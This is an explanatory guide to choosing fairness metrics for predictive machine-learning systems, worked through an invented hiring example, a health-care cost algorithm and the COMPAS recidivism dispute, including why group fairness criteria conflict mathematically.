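# Choosing a fairness metric for a machine-learning system

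## What fairness metrics are and why there are so many

A fairness metric is a number that measures how far a predictive system departs from a fairness definition, which is a stated condition of fair treatment. One such definition requires a bank's credit model to give good ratings to equal shares of men and women. If 81% of the men and 75% of the women get good ratings, the model fails the definition, and the gap of six percentage points is a fairness metric. Employers, banks, universities and courts rely on predictions from machine learning, which is software that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new people. Researchers have devised many fairness metrics to check whether such predictions put people at a disadvantage because of sex, ethnicity or similar traits. A system can meet some definitions and fail others, so anyone who wants to know whether it is fair has to decide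 which definition to apply.

### The vocabulary of a prediction

Sex and ethnicity are protected attributes, which means that unequal treatment based on them is suspect. Discrimination law lists protected attributes for fields such as employment, credit and housing. In other fields, someone has to choose them. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) that even the racial groups worth comparing vary with the cultural context.

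A model learns from records that pair each person's features, such as education or payment history, with a label, the outcome recorded for that person. The label may be close to the truth, as with a good blood test for a disease, or it may only record someone's decision, such as a manager's decision about a job applicant. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, point out that a university can train its model on who was admitted, which is a human judgement, or on who later graduated with high marks, which is an observable fact.

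One value of the label is called "positive" and the other "negative". A positive label can be good for the person, as in hiring, or bad, as in a model of criminal risk. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose label is positive.

The model computes a score for each new person, often between 0 and 1. The prediction is positive if the score is at or above a threshold and negative if it is below. Makhlouf and colleagues illustrate this with twelve invented job applicants and a threshold of 0.5. In their example, a label of 1 means the employer hired the person, and a prediction of 1 means the model recommends hiring them.

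| Applicant | Education level | Job experience | Age | Marital status | Label | Score | Prediction | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female 1 | 8 | 2 | 39 | single | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | FP |
| Female 2 | 8 | 2 | 26 | married | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | FN |
| Female 3 | 12 | 8 | 32 | married | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | TP |
| Female 4 | 11 | 3 | 35 | single | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | TN |
| Female 5 | 9 | 5 | 29 | married | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | FN |
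| Male 1 | 11 | 3 | 34 | single | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | TP |
| Male 2 | 8 | 0 | 48 | married | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | TN |
| Male 3 | 7 | 3 | 43 | single | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | FN |
| Male 4 | 8 | 2 | 26 | married | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | TP |
| Male 5 | 8 | 2 | 41 | single | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | FP |
| Male 6 | 12 | 8 | 30 | single | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | TP |
| Male 7 | 10 | 2 | 28 | married | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | FN |

A true positive (TP) is a person with a positive label and a positive prediction, and a true negative (TN) is one with a negative label and a negative prediction. A false positive (FP) has a negative label but a positive prediction, and a false negative (FN) has a positive label but a negative prediction. A confusion matrix is a table of predictions against labels that shows the number of people in each cell. The example has one matrix for each sex.

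| | Women, label positive | Women, label negative | Men, label positive | Men, label negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | TP = 1 | FP = 1 | TP = 3 | FP = 1 |
| Predicted negative | FN = 2 | TN = 1 | FN = 2 | TN = 1 |

The base rate is 3/5 for the women and 5/7 for the men.

These counts depend on the threshold as much as on the model. With the same scores, the model would accept two men and no women if the threshold were raised to 0.6, and five of the seven men and three of the five women if it were lowered to 0.3.

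### How the definitions multiplied

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers who studied school and employment tests began to define unfairness in tests mathematically. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) matches their formulas with modern fairness metrics. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described what is now called predictive parity. Petersen and Novick set out equalized odds in 1976. By then Richard Darlington had proved that two earlier criteria were incompatible except in special cases. The work then largely stopped. Cole later wrote that it had produced no generally agreed method for judging whether a test is fair, and Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute the collapse to the lack of any clear reason to prefer one criterion over another.

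Computer scientists took up the subject in earnest around 2011. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from a credit card company that used tracking data to decide which cards to show to visitors to its website. They proposed that a system should treat similar people similarly, and gave the idea an exact form. Let d(x, y) be the distance between persons x and y for the task at hand, small when they are alike in what matters. Let M(x) be the chances of each outcome that the system gives to x. Fairness then requires

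D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair, where D measures how far apart two sets of chances are. Two applicants who hardly differ in creditworthiness must face hardly different odds. Dwork and colleagues set this against statistical parity, equal rates of positive predictions across groups, which they thought inadequate alone because a system can satisfy it and still treat individuals outrageously.

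Researchers proposed many more definitions of fairness, and wrote many more papers about them, after the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, an American criminal risk score that met one group definition and failed another. In 2018 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gave a tutorial titled *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics*. A later count of the metrics in use reached 144.

In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) applied 20 definitions of fairness to a single case. They trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on the records of 1,000 German loan applicants. Because the data contain no single women, they compared married or divorced women with married or divorced men. The model met six definitions, partly met two and failed eight. Verma and Rubin did not test the other four because those require a diagram of causes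 and effects, which does not come with a trained model.

The tally is less reliable than it looks. One of the six passes belongs to a second model, which they trained without the applicants' sex. They also set no tolerance in advance. On one definition they dismissed a gap of 46% against 49% as minor and passed the model, but on another they failed it for a gap of 81% against 75%. The definitions require equality, but real data are never exactly equal, so someone has to decide how large a gap to allow. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that it can also matter whether the gap is measured by subtracting the two rates or dividing them. If a bank approves 2% of one group and 1% of another, the difference is only one percentage point, but the second group's chance of approval is half the first's. In experiments reported in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*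 (2026), the verdict on a single model and dataset changed with the metric, the threshold and the way people were divided into groups.

Some fairness metrics differ only in name. Mitchell and colleagues complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology", and the list that Makhlouf and colleagues give supports the complaint. Statistical parity is also called demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and, confusingly, group fairness. Equalized odds has at least four other names. Even without the synonyms, dozens of different conditions remain.

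### Why one definition will not do

People have argued about what fairness is for millennia, and expressing it as a formula does not settle the argument. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways, some of them conflicting, and that which one fits depends on the context. They distinguish disagreements about how to measure a shared understanding of fairness, which are technical, from disagreements about what fairness means, which are about values even when both sides use equations.

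In his tutorial, Narayanan welcomed the large number of definitions. He saw little use in looking for a single correct one, because technical arguments cannot settle moral debates. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) still lists finding a single, universally applicable definition among the field's major challenges. *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that nearly all the prominent definitions have subtle flaws that can do serious harm when engineers use them as objectives. That criticism is compatible with Narayanan's position, because a definition can express a real moral concern and still be a bad objective.

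The moral concerns differ because the people affected differ. In the hiring example, the employer hired Female 2, but the model would have rejected her. She might object that the model rejects a larger share of the women the employer hired than of the men it hired. Equal opportunity is the definition that fits this objection. She might also object that the model accepts Male 4, whose education, experience, age and marital status are the same as hers. This objection concerns individual fairness, and comparing group averages would not answer it.

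Female 4 has a harder case to make. The employer rejected her and so does the model, so her rejection is a true negative, which definitions based on prediction errors treat as correct. Yet Male 1 has the same education and experience, is a year younger, and got the job. If something went wrong, it was in the label, the employer's original decision, before the model existed. Statistical parity doesn't use labels, so it is one of the few group definitions under which her rejection counts against the system. The employer may care mostly that the model's acceptances are as reliable for women as for men, which is what predictive parity measures.

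Fairness definitions differ in what they hold fixed when comparing groups or individuals. Statistical parity holds nothing fixed. Equal opportunity compares only people with a positive label, predictive parity only people with a positive prediction, and calibration people with the same score. A variant of statistical parity compares men and women who match on education or another feature that an employer may legitimately consider. The condition of Dwork and colleagues holds fixed everything relevant to the task. Each choice of what to hold fixed produces another definition, and so does each way of combining definitions. The four cells of a confusion matrix alone give eight rates, in four pairs that each add up to one, and researchers have built definitions on most of them.

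The many definitions cover a rather narrow range of problems, as Narayanan has come to stress. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he describes automated hiring tests, such as one-way video interviews assessed by software. Employers use them mostly on applicants for low-paid work in shops and call centres. He thinks the tests demean those applicants, and that none of the dozens of definitions can detect the harm, because each applies to one system at a time and applicants for better-paid jobs never go through this one. He regards metrics as diagnostics at best. Mitchell and colleagues make a related point about bail. A metric can show that a court spreads detention evenly across groups, but not whether the court should have had other options, such as text messages to remind people of their court dates.

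### What "subjective" can mean

Makhlouf and colleagues attribute the variety of definitions to the "inherent subjectivity" of fairness. But "subjectivity" covers several kinds of disagreement that call for different remedies.

People sometimes disagree about fairness because they hold different values, and Jacobs and Wallach use the debate over criminal risk scores as an example. Predictive parity ensures that a high score means the same thing for a Black defendant as for a white one. Equalized odds ensures that the two groups suffer mistakes at comparable rates. Two people could agree on every fact about the courts and still rank these two goals differently, so more data would not resolve their disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach want people to debate such choices openly as questions of value, because the mathematics hides them from the defendants they will affect.

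Other disagreements concern facts. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities on which a decision ought to be based from the measurements that stand in for them. For example, a college may want applicants with grit but have only a survey score to judge it by. One possible belief, which they label "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements reflect the qualities accurately. Another, "we're all equal", is that the groups have similar abilities, so any large gap in the measurements comes from the way they were made or from earlier discrimination. They show that guaranteeing similar treatment for similar people requires the first belief, while methods that aim to remove differences between groups depend on the second.

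In principle one side of such a dispute is right, but it is hard to find out which. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups, one of which is much more likely to be arrested for the same crime. Their recorded reoffending rates will differ even if their true rates do not, and nobody can normally measure the true rates. Anyone who picks a metric here is therefore making an assumption about the true rates, and should be able to state it.

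Even people who agree on values and trust the records must still judge which metric suits the context. Makhlouf and colleagues observe that in hiring, a false negative is the more serious error because it turns away a qualified applicant. When an employer predicts whom to fire, a false positive is more serious because it leads to the dismissal of someone who does the job well. The same person should therefore choose different metrics for the two systems. This kind of disagreement is the easiest to resolve of those that seem subjective, because knowledge of the setting can often settle it. Makhlouf and colleagues even say that there are so many definitions of fairness because different definitions suit different scenarios.

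### Two distinctions that sort the definitions

Most definitions of fairness can be classified as group or individual, and as observational or causal. Group fairness compares statistics across groups, while individual fairness concerns how each person is treated, usually compared with similar people. An observational metric needs only the recorded data and the predictions. A causal metric depends on what would happen if the protected attribute, or something it affects, were different, so it requires assumptions about what causes what. Researchers usually draw those assumptions as a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects.

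| | Observational | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Group** | Statistical parity: the model accepts the same share of women as of men | Total effect: the model would accept the same share of applicants if all were women as if all were men |
| **Individual** | Similar treatment of similar people: applicants alike in what matters for the job get alike predictions | Counterfactual fairness: each applicant would get the same prediction had she been a man, or he a woman |

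The same model can fail a statistical fairness metric and satisfy a causal one. Suppose a firm advertises a job in two places, one read mostly by experienced men and the other mostly by women who have just left school. A model that looks only at experience will accept a larger share of the men, so it fails statistical parity. But the applicants differ in experience because of where the firm advertised, not because of their sex, so the total effect of sex on the prediction could be zero.

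In the bottom row, similar treatment compares two real people, whereas counterfactual fairness compares a person with what *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls her "counterfactual self". To test a different definition, Verma and Rubin changed only the entry for sex in each file, and the prediction changed for 8.8% of applicants. Counterfactual fairness also requires working out which other entries would have changed. Female 2 and Male 4 have identical files apart from sex, but if employers in her trade give men experience sooner, then as a man she would have had more experience than Male 4, and she should be compared with that more experienced man.

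Such claims about how one person's life would have gone differently are the hardest to support. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, rank the causal definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causation ladder", whose rungs, from lowest to highest, are observing, intervening, and imagining how a particular case would have gone otherwise. Definitions on higher rungs are harder to use in practice.

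The difference between the rows may be shallower than it seems. According to *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), the important difference is in what a definition assumes about the world, and each row can accommodate different assumptions. Someone who trusts the data can measure similarity on the recorded features, or can ask for equal calibration across groups. Someone who believes that discrimination has depressed one group's test scores can raise those scores before comparing individuals, or can require equal acceptance rates. Two people who choose definitions from the same row may therefore disagree more deeply than two who choose from different rows.

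## Choosing among the group metrics

Most observational group definitions belong to one of three families. Independence compares how often each group gets a positive prediction. Separation compares the predictions of people with the same label, such as the women and men an employer hired. Sufficiency compares the labels of people with the same prediction or score.

In the formulas below, A is the protected attribute (w for women, m for men), Y the label, Ŷ the prediction and S the score. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) is the share of women who get a positive prediction. Further conditions after the bar narrow the group, so P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = w) is the share of women with a positive label who get a positive prediction.

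The table covers the twelve job applicants of Makhlouf and colleagues and the definitions that need only predictions and labels.

| Definition | What must be equal | Women | Men | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Acceptance rate, (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.40 | 0.57 | No |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate, TP / (TP + FN) | 0.33 | 0.60 | No |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
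| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 0.33, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.50 | No |
| Predictive parity | Precision, TP / (TP + FP) | 0.50 | 0.75 | No |
| Negative predictive parity | Negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN) | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | Precision and negative predictive value | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.75, 0.33 | No |
| Overall accuracy equality | Accuracy, (TP + TN) / everyone | 0.40 | 0.57 | No |
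| Treatment equality | FN / FP | 2 | 2 | Yes |

The same twelve predictions pass three tests and fail the other six. The employer could truthfully report equal false positive rates, and a rejected applicant could still correctly reply that the model recommends only a third of the women the employer hired, compared with three-fifths of the men. With groups this small, changing one prediction would reverse several of the test results, so the figures only illustrate how the definitions work.

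Researchers use some of the three families more than others. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) looked at 21 recent studies that measured a model's fairness. Eleven used equal opportunity, ten used statistical parity and eight used equalized odds, but only three used predictive parity and two used calibration.

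### Independence

Statistical parity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = m)

Demographic parity fits the complaint that a system gives one group fewer chances, regardless of who deserved them according to the records. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend it when a law or policy requires balanced acceptance. They also recommend it when the label comes from a flawed measurement, because the metric ignores labels.

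Because the metric leaves out the label, it gives no information about who gets accepted within each group. In one invented example, a model accepts six of ten women and six of ten men but rejects half of the qualified women. A hostile employer could exploit this by accepting men and women at the same rate while choosing the men carefully and the women at random. The women would then do worse in the job, and their record would seem to justify the employer's prejudice.

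When base rates really differ between groups, even a perfect predictor fails statistical parity. For some outcomes, nobody would want equal rates. In a 2020 essay that appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus give the example of arrests for violent crime, which men commit more often than women.

Conditional statistical parity, the variant that compares people who match on a set of legitimate factors E, requires

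P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | E = e, A = m) for every value e

Suppose the employer may consider education and experience. Among applicants with education 8 and experience 2, the model accepts one of two women and both men. Among those with education 11 and experience 3, it rejects Female 4 and accepts Male 1. It treats the sexes alike only among those with education 12 and experience 8, so it doesn't satisfy the definition. Four of the twelve applicants have no match of the other sex, so the metric leaves them out. Adding more factors makes the comparison fairer but leaves more people unmatched.

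The result depends largely on the choice of E. An employer who may count any factor as legitimate can explain away almost any gap, so Makhlouf and colleagues want experts in the field or legal officers to choose E.

### Separation

Equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = m) for y = 1 and y = 0

Equal opportunity requires only the condition for y = 1, and predictive equality requires only the condition for y = 0. Equal opportunity fits Female 2's complaint, which Female 5 could also make. Predictive equality fits the complaint of someone whom a face recognition system wrongly matches to a suspect on security footage, if the system makes this mistake more often for people of their ethnic group.

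Either half of equalized odds, used alone, leaves one kind of error unchecked. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a case with three women and 97 men in which the model satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts exactly half of the qualified applicants of each sex. But it also accepts 94 unqualified men and no unqualified woman.

Even equalized odds can leave a large gap between groups. Suppose 16 of 20 men and 2 of 20 women are qualified, and an employer hires eight of the qualified men and one of the qualified women. Equalized odds holds because half of the qualified people in each group get a job and nobody else does. Whether the result is fair depends on why so few of the women are qualified, which the metric does not take into account. Kusner and Loftus describe a similar problem in lending. If employers discriminate against people with disabilities, those people will find it harder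 to repay loans, and a lender can satisfy equal opportunity while its decisions still reflect that disadvantage.

A model can have unequal error rates across groups even when it applies the same rule to everyone. Barr and colleagues retell an example from Grant (2023) in which professional thieves have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs 10%. A model rates every professional as high risk and every amateur as low risk. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A high-risk rating is correct 90% of the time in both groups, but the false positive rate is 53% in the first and 1% in the second, entirely because the groups have different mixes of professionals and amateurs.

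A related definition, balance, compares groups' average scores among people with the same label. Among the people the employer hired, the average score is 0.30 for women and 0.50 for men. Among those it rejected, the average is 0.35 for women and 0.30 for men. The women it rejected scored higher, on average, than the women it hired. The model is therefore nearly useless for ranking women, which can't be seen from the equal false positive rates.

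### Sufficiency

Predictive parity requires

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = w) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = m)

Only half of the women the model recommends have a positive label, compared with three-quarters of the men, so an employer who notices may start to discount its recommendations of women. Predictive parity requires these two shares to be equal. Conditional use accuracy equality also requires negative predictions to be correct equally often for both groups. Barr and colleagues call this stricter condition "predictive parity", so anyone comparing published results should check the formula.

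Predictive parity does not limit how many qualified people a model rejects. A model can also satisfy it by rejecting the people it scores highest. If the employer in the example rejected Male 1 and Male 6, the two highest scorers, precision for the men would fall to 0.50 and match the women's. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) discusses proofs that a decision maker who wants the best results while keeping precision equal may have to accept people with lower chances of success and reject people with higher ones. Critics call this cherry-picking. Statistical parity and equal true or false positive rates never require it, though they may require a different threshold for each group.

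Calibration applies the idea of sufficiency to scores:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = w) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = m) for every score s

In the hiring example, half of the women and half of the men who score 0.5 have a positive label. One woman and one man score 0.3, and both have positive labels. At 0.1, the only woman has a positive label but just one of the two men does, so calibration fails because of a single person. Real audits avoid this by grouping scores into bins. With bin boundaries at 0.4 and 0.6, two-thirds of each sex in the lowest bin have positive labels, as do half of each sex in the middle bin. Calibration therefore holds in these two bins, and the top bin allows no comparison because it contains no women.

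Precision still differs, because two of the four accepted men scored 0.8 and both accepted women scored 0.5. A given score is equally reliable for both sexes, but the men's scores tend to be higher, and calibration does not show whether this difference is justified. Female 3 and Male 6 have the same education and experience, and the employer hired both, yet she scores 0.5 and he scores 0.8.

A stricter version, well-calibration, requires the score to equal the frequency of positive labels, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have a positive label. The model in the example is far from well-calibrated. Two-thirds of the applicants with scores below 0.4 got the job, so their scores are too low, for both women and men.

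### Accuracy, and a proposition that fails

Overall accuracy equality and treatment equality belong to none of the three families. Accuracy counts false negatives and false positives equally. In one of the survey's examples, the model is right about five of eight women and five of eight men, but its only mistakes are rejecting qualified women and accepting unqualified men. Treatment equality compares the ratio of false negatives to false positives, regardless of the total number of errors, so a model can satisfy it while being right about two of eight women and five of eight men.

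Makhlouf and colleagues state, as Proposition 5.3, that a model that meets equalized odds or conditional use accuracy equality always has equal accuracy across groups. This is wrong. If p is a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and TNR its true negative rate (one minus the false positive rate), then

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.6 in each of two groups of 100 people, so that equalized odds holds. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the model is right about 45 of the 50 positives and 30 of the 50 negatives, for an accuracy of 0.75. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, it is right about 18 of the 20 positives and 48 of the 80 negatives, for an accuracy of 0.66.

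Under equalized odds, the gap in accuracy between groups equals the difference in their base rates multiplied by the difference between TPR and TNR. The proposition therefore holds only if the base rates are equal or the model classifies positives and negatives equally well. The survey's own example of 20 men and 20 women contradicts it, because equalized odds holds but the employer makes the correct decision for 12 of the men and 19 of the women. The half of the proposition about conditional use accuracy equality fails in the same way when acceptance rates differ. An auditor therefore cannot substitute one of these definitions for another, or conclude from a gap in accuracy that error rates are unequal.

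### Can the label be trusted?

Separation and sufficiency both treat the label as correct. In bail decisions, the usual label is rearrest, which is misleading when police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar flaw in credit records. Some records cover only loans from formal institutions, so they understate how reliably immigrants who borrowed informally have repaid.

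The best-documented case comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients who need extra care. Its developers trained it to predict medical costs, assuming that sicker patients cost more. The algorithm did not use race.

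The algorithm looked fair when judged by its own label, the cost of care. At one large academic hospital, Black patients with the median score went on to cost an average of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so the scores were close to calibrated. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of the health system all reduce the care that Black patients receive.

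Statistical parity would not have exposed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, so it selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. By that metric the algorithm favoured Black patients, but they were also considerably sicker, and the metric does not account for need. An auditor who followed the usual advice to fall back on statistical parity when the label is unreliable would have reached the wrong conclusion.

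A better label exposed the bias. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the groups were equally ill at the margin, which raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions. When the team trained new models, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% with costs as the label and 26.7% with a count of active chronic conditions. This near doubling is a more realistic guide to what changing the label can achieve.

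*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The exact figures may well differ elsewhere, but the mechanism is probably the same because predicting costs was standard practice across the industry. Anyone who distrusts a label should therefore look for a better one before choosing a metric that doesn't use labels.

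### Missing outcomes

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It can leave a whole row of the confusion matrix empty, so any metric that needs that row cannot be calculated.

Suppose the label in the hiring example measured job performance, and the employer had hired only the six people the model recommended. The employer could still calculate precision, which would be 0.50 for the women and 0.75 for the men. It could not calculate true or false positive rates, because it would not know that Female 2 and Female 5 would have done well. In bail decisions, a positive prediction means high risk and leads to detention, so the missing outcomes are those of the people predicted positive. A court that followed the model could check its predictions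 for the people it released, but it could not calculate precision, which depends on the people it detained.

Statistical parity can be calculated without knowing outcomes. The other metrics require assumptions about any outcomes that are missing. One method is to fit a model to the people whose outcomes are known and apply it to the rest, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that models can perform badly on kinds of people absent from their data. Another is to trust past decisions and assume that defendants of a kind no judge ever released would all have committed crimes, though they consider such assumptions unlikely to hold. A lender that reports equal true positive rates should therefore explain how it estimated repayment by the people it turned down.

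### Who is harmed by which error

Equal opportunity usually suits predictions that bring a benefit, as in hiring, where false negatives do more harm. Predictive equality suits predictions that impose a burden, as in criminal risk scoring. Developers decide which outcome to call positive, so the names alone are not a safe guide. If a bank codes default as positive, a reliable borrower it refuses is a false positive, and equal opportunity compares how well the model catches defaulters across groups.

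The choice of metric also depends on what happens after the prediction. Makhlouf and colleagues weigh the errors of systems that predict child maltreatment in two different ways. In one place they emphasize precision, because a positive prediction may lead to a child being placed in foster care. Elsewhere they call a false positive the less damaging error, because it leads only to a useless intervention. Both views are reasonable, but for different interventions, so knowing that a system predicts maltreatment isn't enough to choose its metric.

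People on opposite sides of a decision may also rank the errors differently. A lender loses more from an unpaid loan than it earns in interest from a good one, so it cares about precision. An applicant who could repay cares about the chance of being approved. Makhlouf and colleagues side with the applicants because, they argue, the lender's concern is profit, not fairness.

The standard metrics also assume that a positive decision affects everyone the same way. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment with severe side effects, which helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. Following Baumann and colleagues, they assign a value to each combination of decision and outcome and compare the average value across groups. Statistical parity is the special case in which every acceptance is worth 1 and every rejection 0.

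Suppose instead that getting the job is worth 1 to a qualified applicant and −1 to an unqualified one, who will soon lose it. The average benefit is then (1 − 1)/5 = 0 for the women and (3 − 1)/7 = 0.29 for the men, so the gap is 0.29, compared with 0.17 under statistical parity. These values are invented, and in practice someone would have to defend them. But using statistical parity also means accepting a set of values, without discussing them. This method still gives the same value to everyone with the same decision and outcome. Mitchell and colleagues object that being refused a loan for education probably affects someone's life very differently from being refused one for a holiday home.

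### Thresholds that move

Some organisations often move the threshold. A lender may raise it in a recession, and a child protection agency may adjust it to the number of foster places available. In the hiring example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 changes none of the verdicts. At 0.2, however, the model also accepts Female 4. It then accepts 80% of the women and 71% of the men, which reverses the gap in acceptance rates. The false positive rates, which were equal, become 1.0 for the women and 0.5 for the men.

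Makhlouf and colleagues recommend calibration for systems whose threshold can change, because its formula doesn't include a threshold. Barr and colleagues also prefer metrics that use scores. This is sensible, but people are affected by the decisions made from those scores, and calibrated scores can still produce unequal decisions at any given threshold. An auditor would do better to both check calibration and calculate the error rates at each threshold the organisation is likely to use.

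Barr and colleagues go further and advise against all metrics based on the confusion matrix when base rates differ substantially for no apparent reason, because an auditor cannot then tell whether a gap comes from biased data or from the base rates. That seems too strict. Unequal base rates make some definitions impossible to satisfy together and make any gap harder to interpret, but an auditor can still count how many qualified women a model rejects, and those women have a complaint whatever the base rates are.

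## What to do when group metrics conflict

When base rates differ between groups, equalizing one metric across groups usually makes another unequal. Whoever chooses the metric therefore also chooses which inequality to accept. The best-known dispute over such a choice is about COMPAS.

### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS tool rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "high risk" means a score of 5 or more.

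| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| High risk, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a high-risk rating, while white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, a property called predictive parity. ProPublica agreed that about 60% of these ratings were correct for each group, but objected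 that the errors affected the groups unequally. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp reanalysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the institute where Bechtel worked.

Criminal history explains only part of the gap in false positives. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

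ProPublica's data had flaws, but they do not overturn its finding. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* acknowledges an error that affected four of 10,985 defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a larger error, which left too many reoffenders in the two-year files. This inflates the base rates and the precision. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from non-reoffenders and the second only from reoffenders.

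Northpointe's defence also depends on which protected attribute one examines. In the top risk category, 61% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use.

### Why both sides' figures were right

Chouldechova showed that a single equation links the rates that ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about. Take a group of N people with base rate p. If the model's false negative rate is FNR, it finds N × p × (1 − FNR) true positives. If its precision is PPV (for "positive predictive value"), it produces (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Dividing the number of false positives by the N × (1 − p) people with negative labels gives the false positive rate:

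FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that two groups both have a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3. In each group, the false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate), where p is the base rate. The last two factors multiply to 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.47. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the false positive rate must be about 0.47. In a group with a base rate of 0.3, the first factor is 0.43, so the false positive rate must be 0.20. Improving the model cannot close this gap while precision and the false negative rate stay at these values.

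The equation also shows how much of the COMPAS gap was unavoidable. With the same precision and false negative rate as white defendants, Black defendants would still have had a false positive rate of 38%, well above the 23% for white defendants.

Perfect precision is an exception, because the false positive rate is then zero in every group. The employer in the earlier example, who hired half of the qualified people of each sex and nobody else, therefore satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds. But the employer's rejections are much less reliable for the group with more qualified people.

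*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions on scores: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people with positive labels, and equal average scores across groups for people with negative labels. A score can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

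The proof is short. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to its number of positive labels, so the group's average score is p. Let y be the average score of people with positive labels and x the average for those with negative labels. Then

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, x must equal both 1 − y and 0.43 × (1 − y). Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conflict disappears, though a model can still fail the conditions. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a judge would not avoid the problem.

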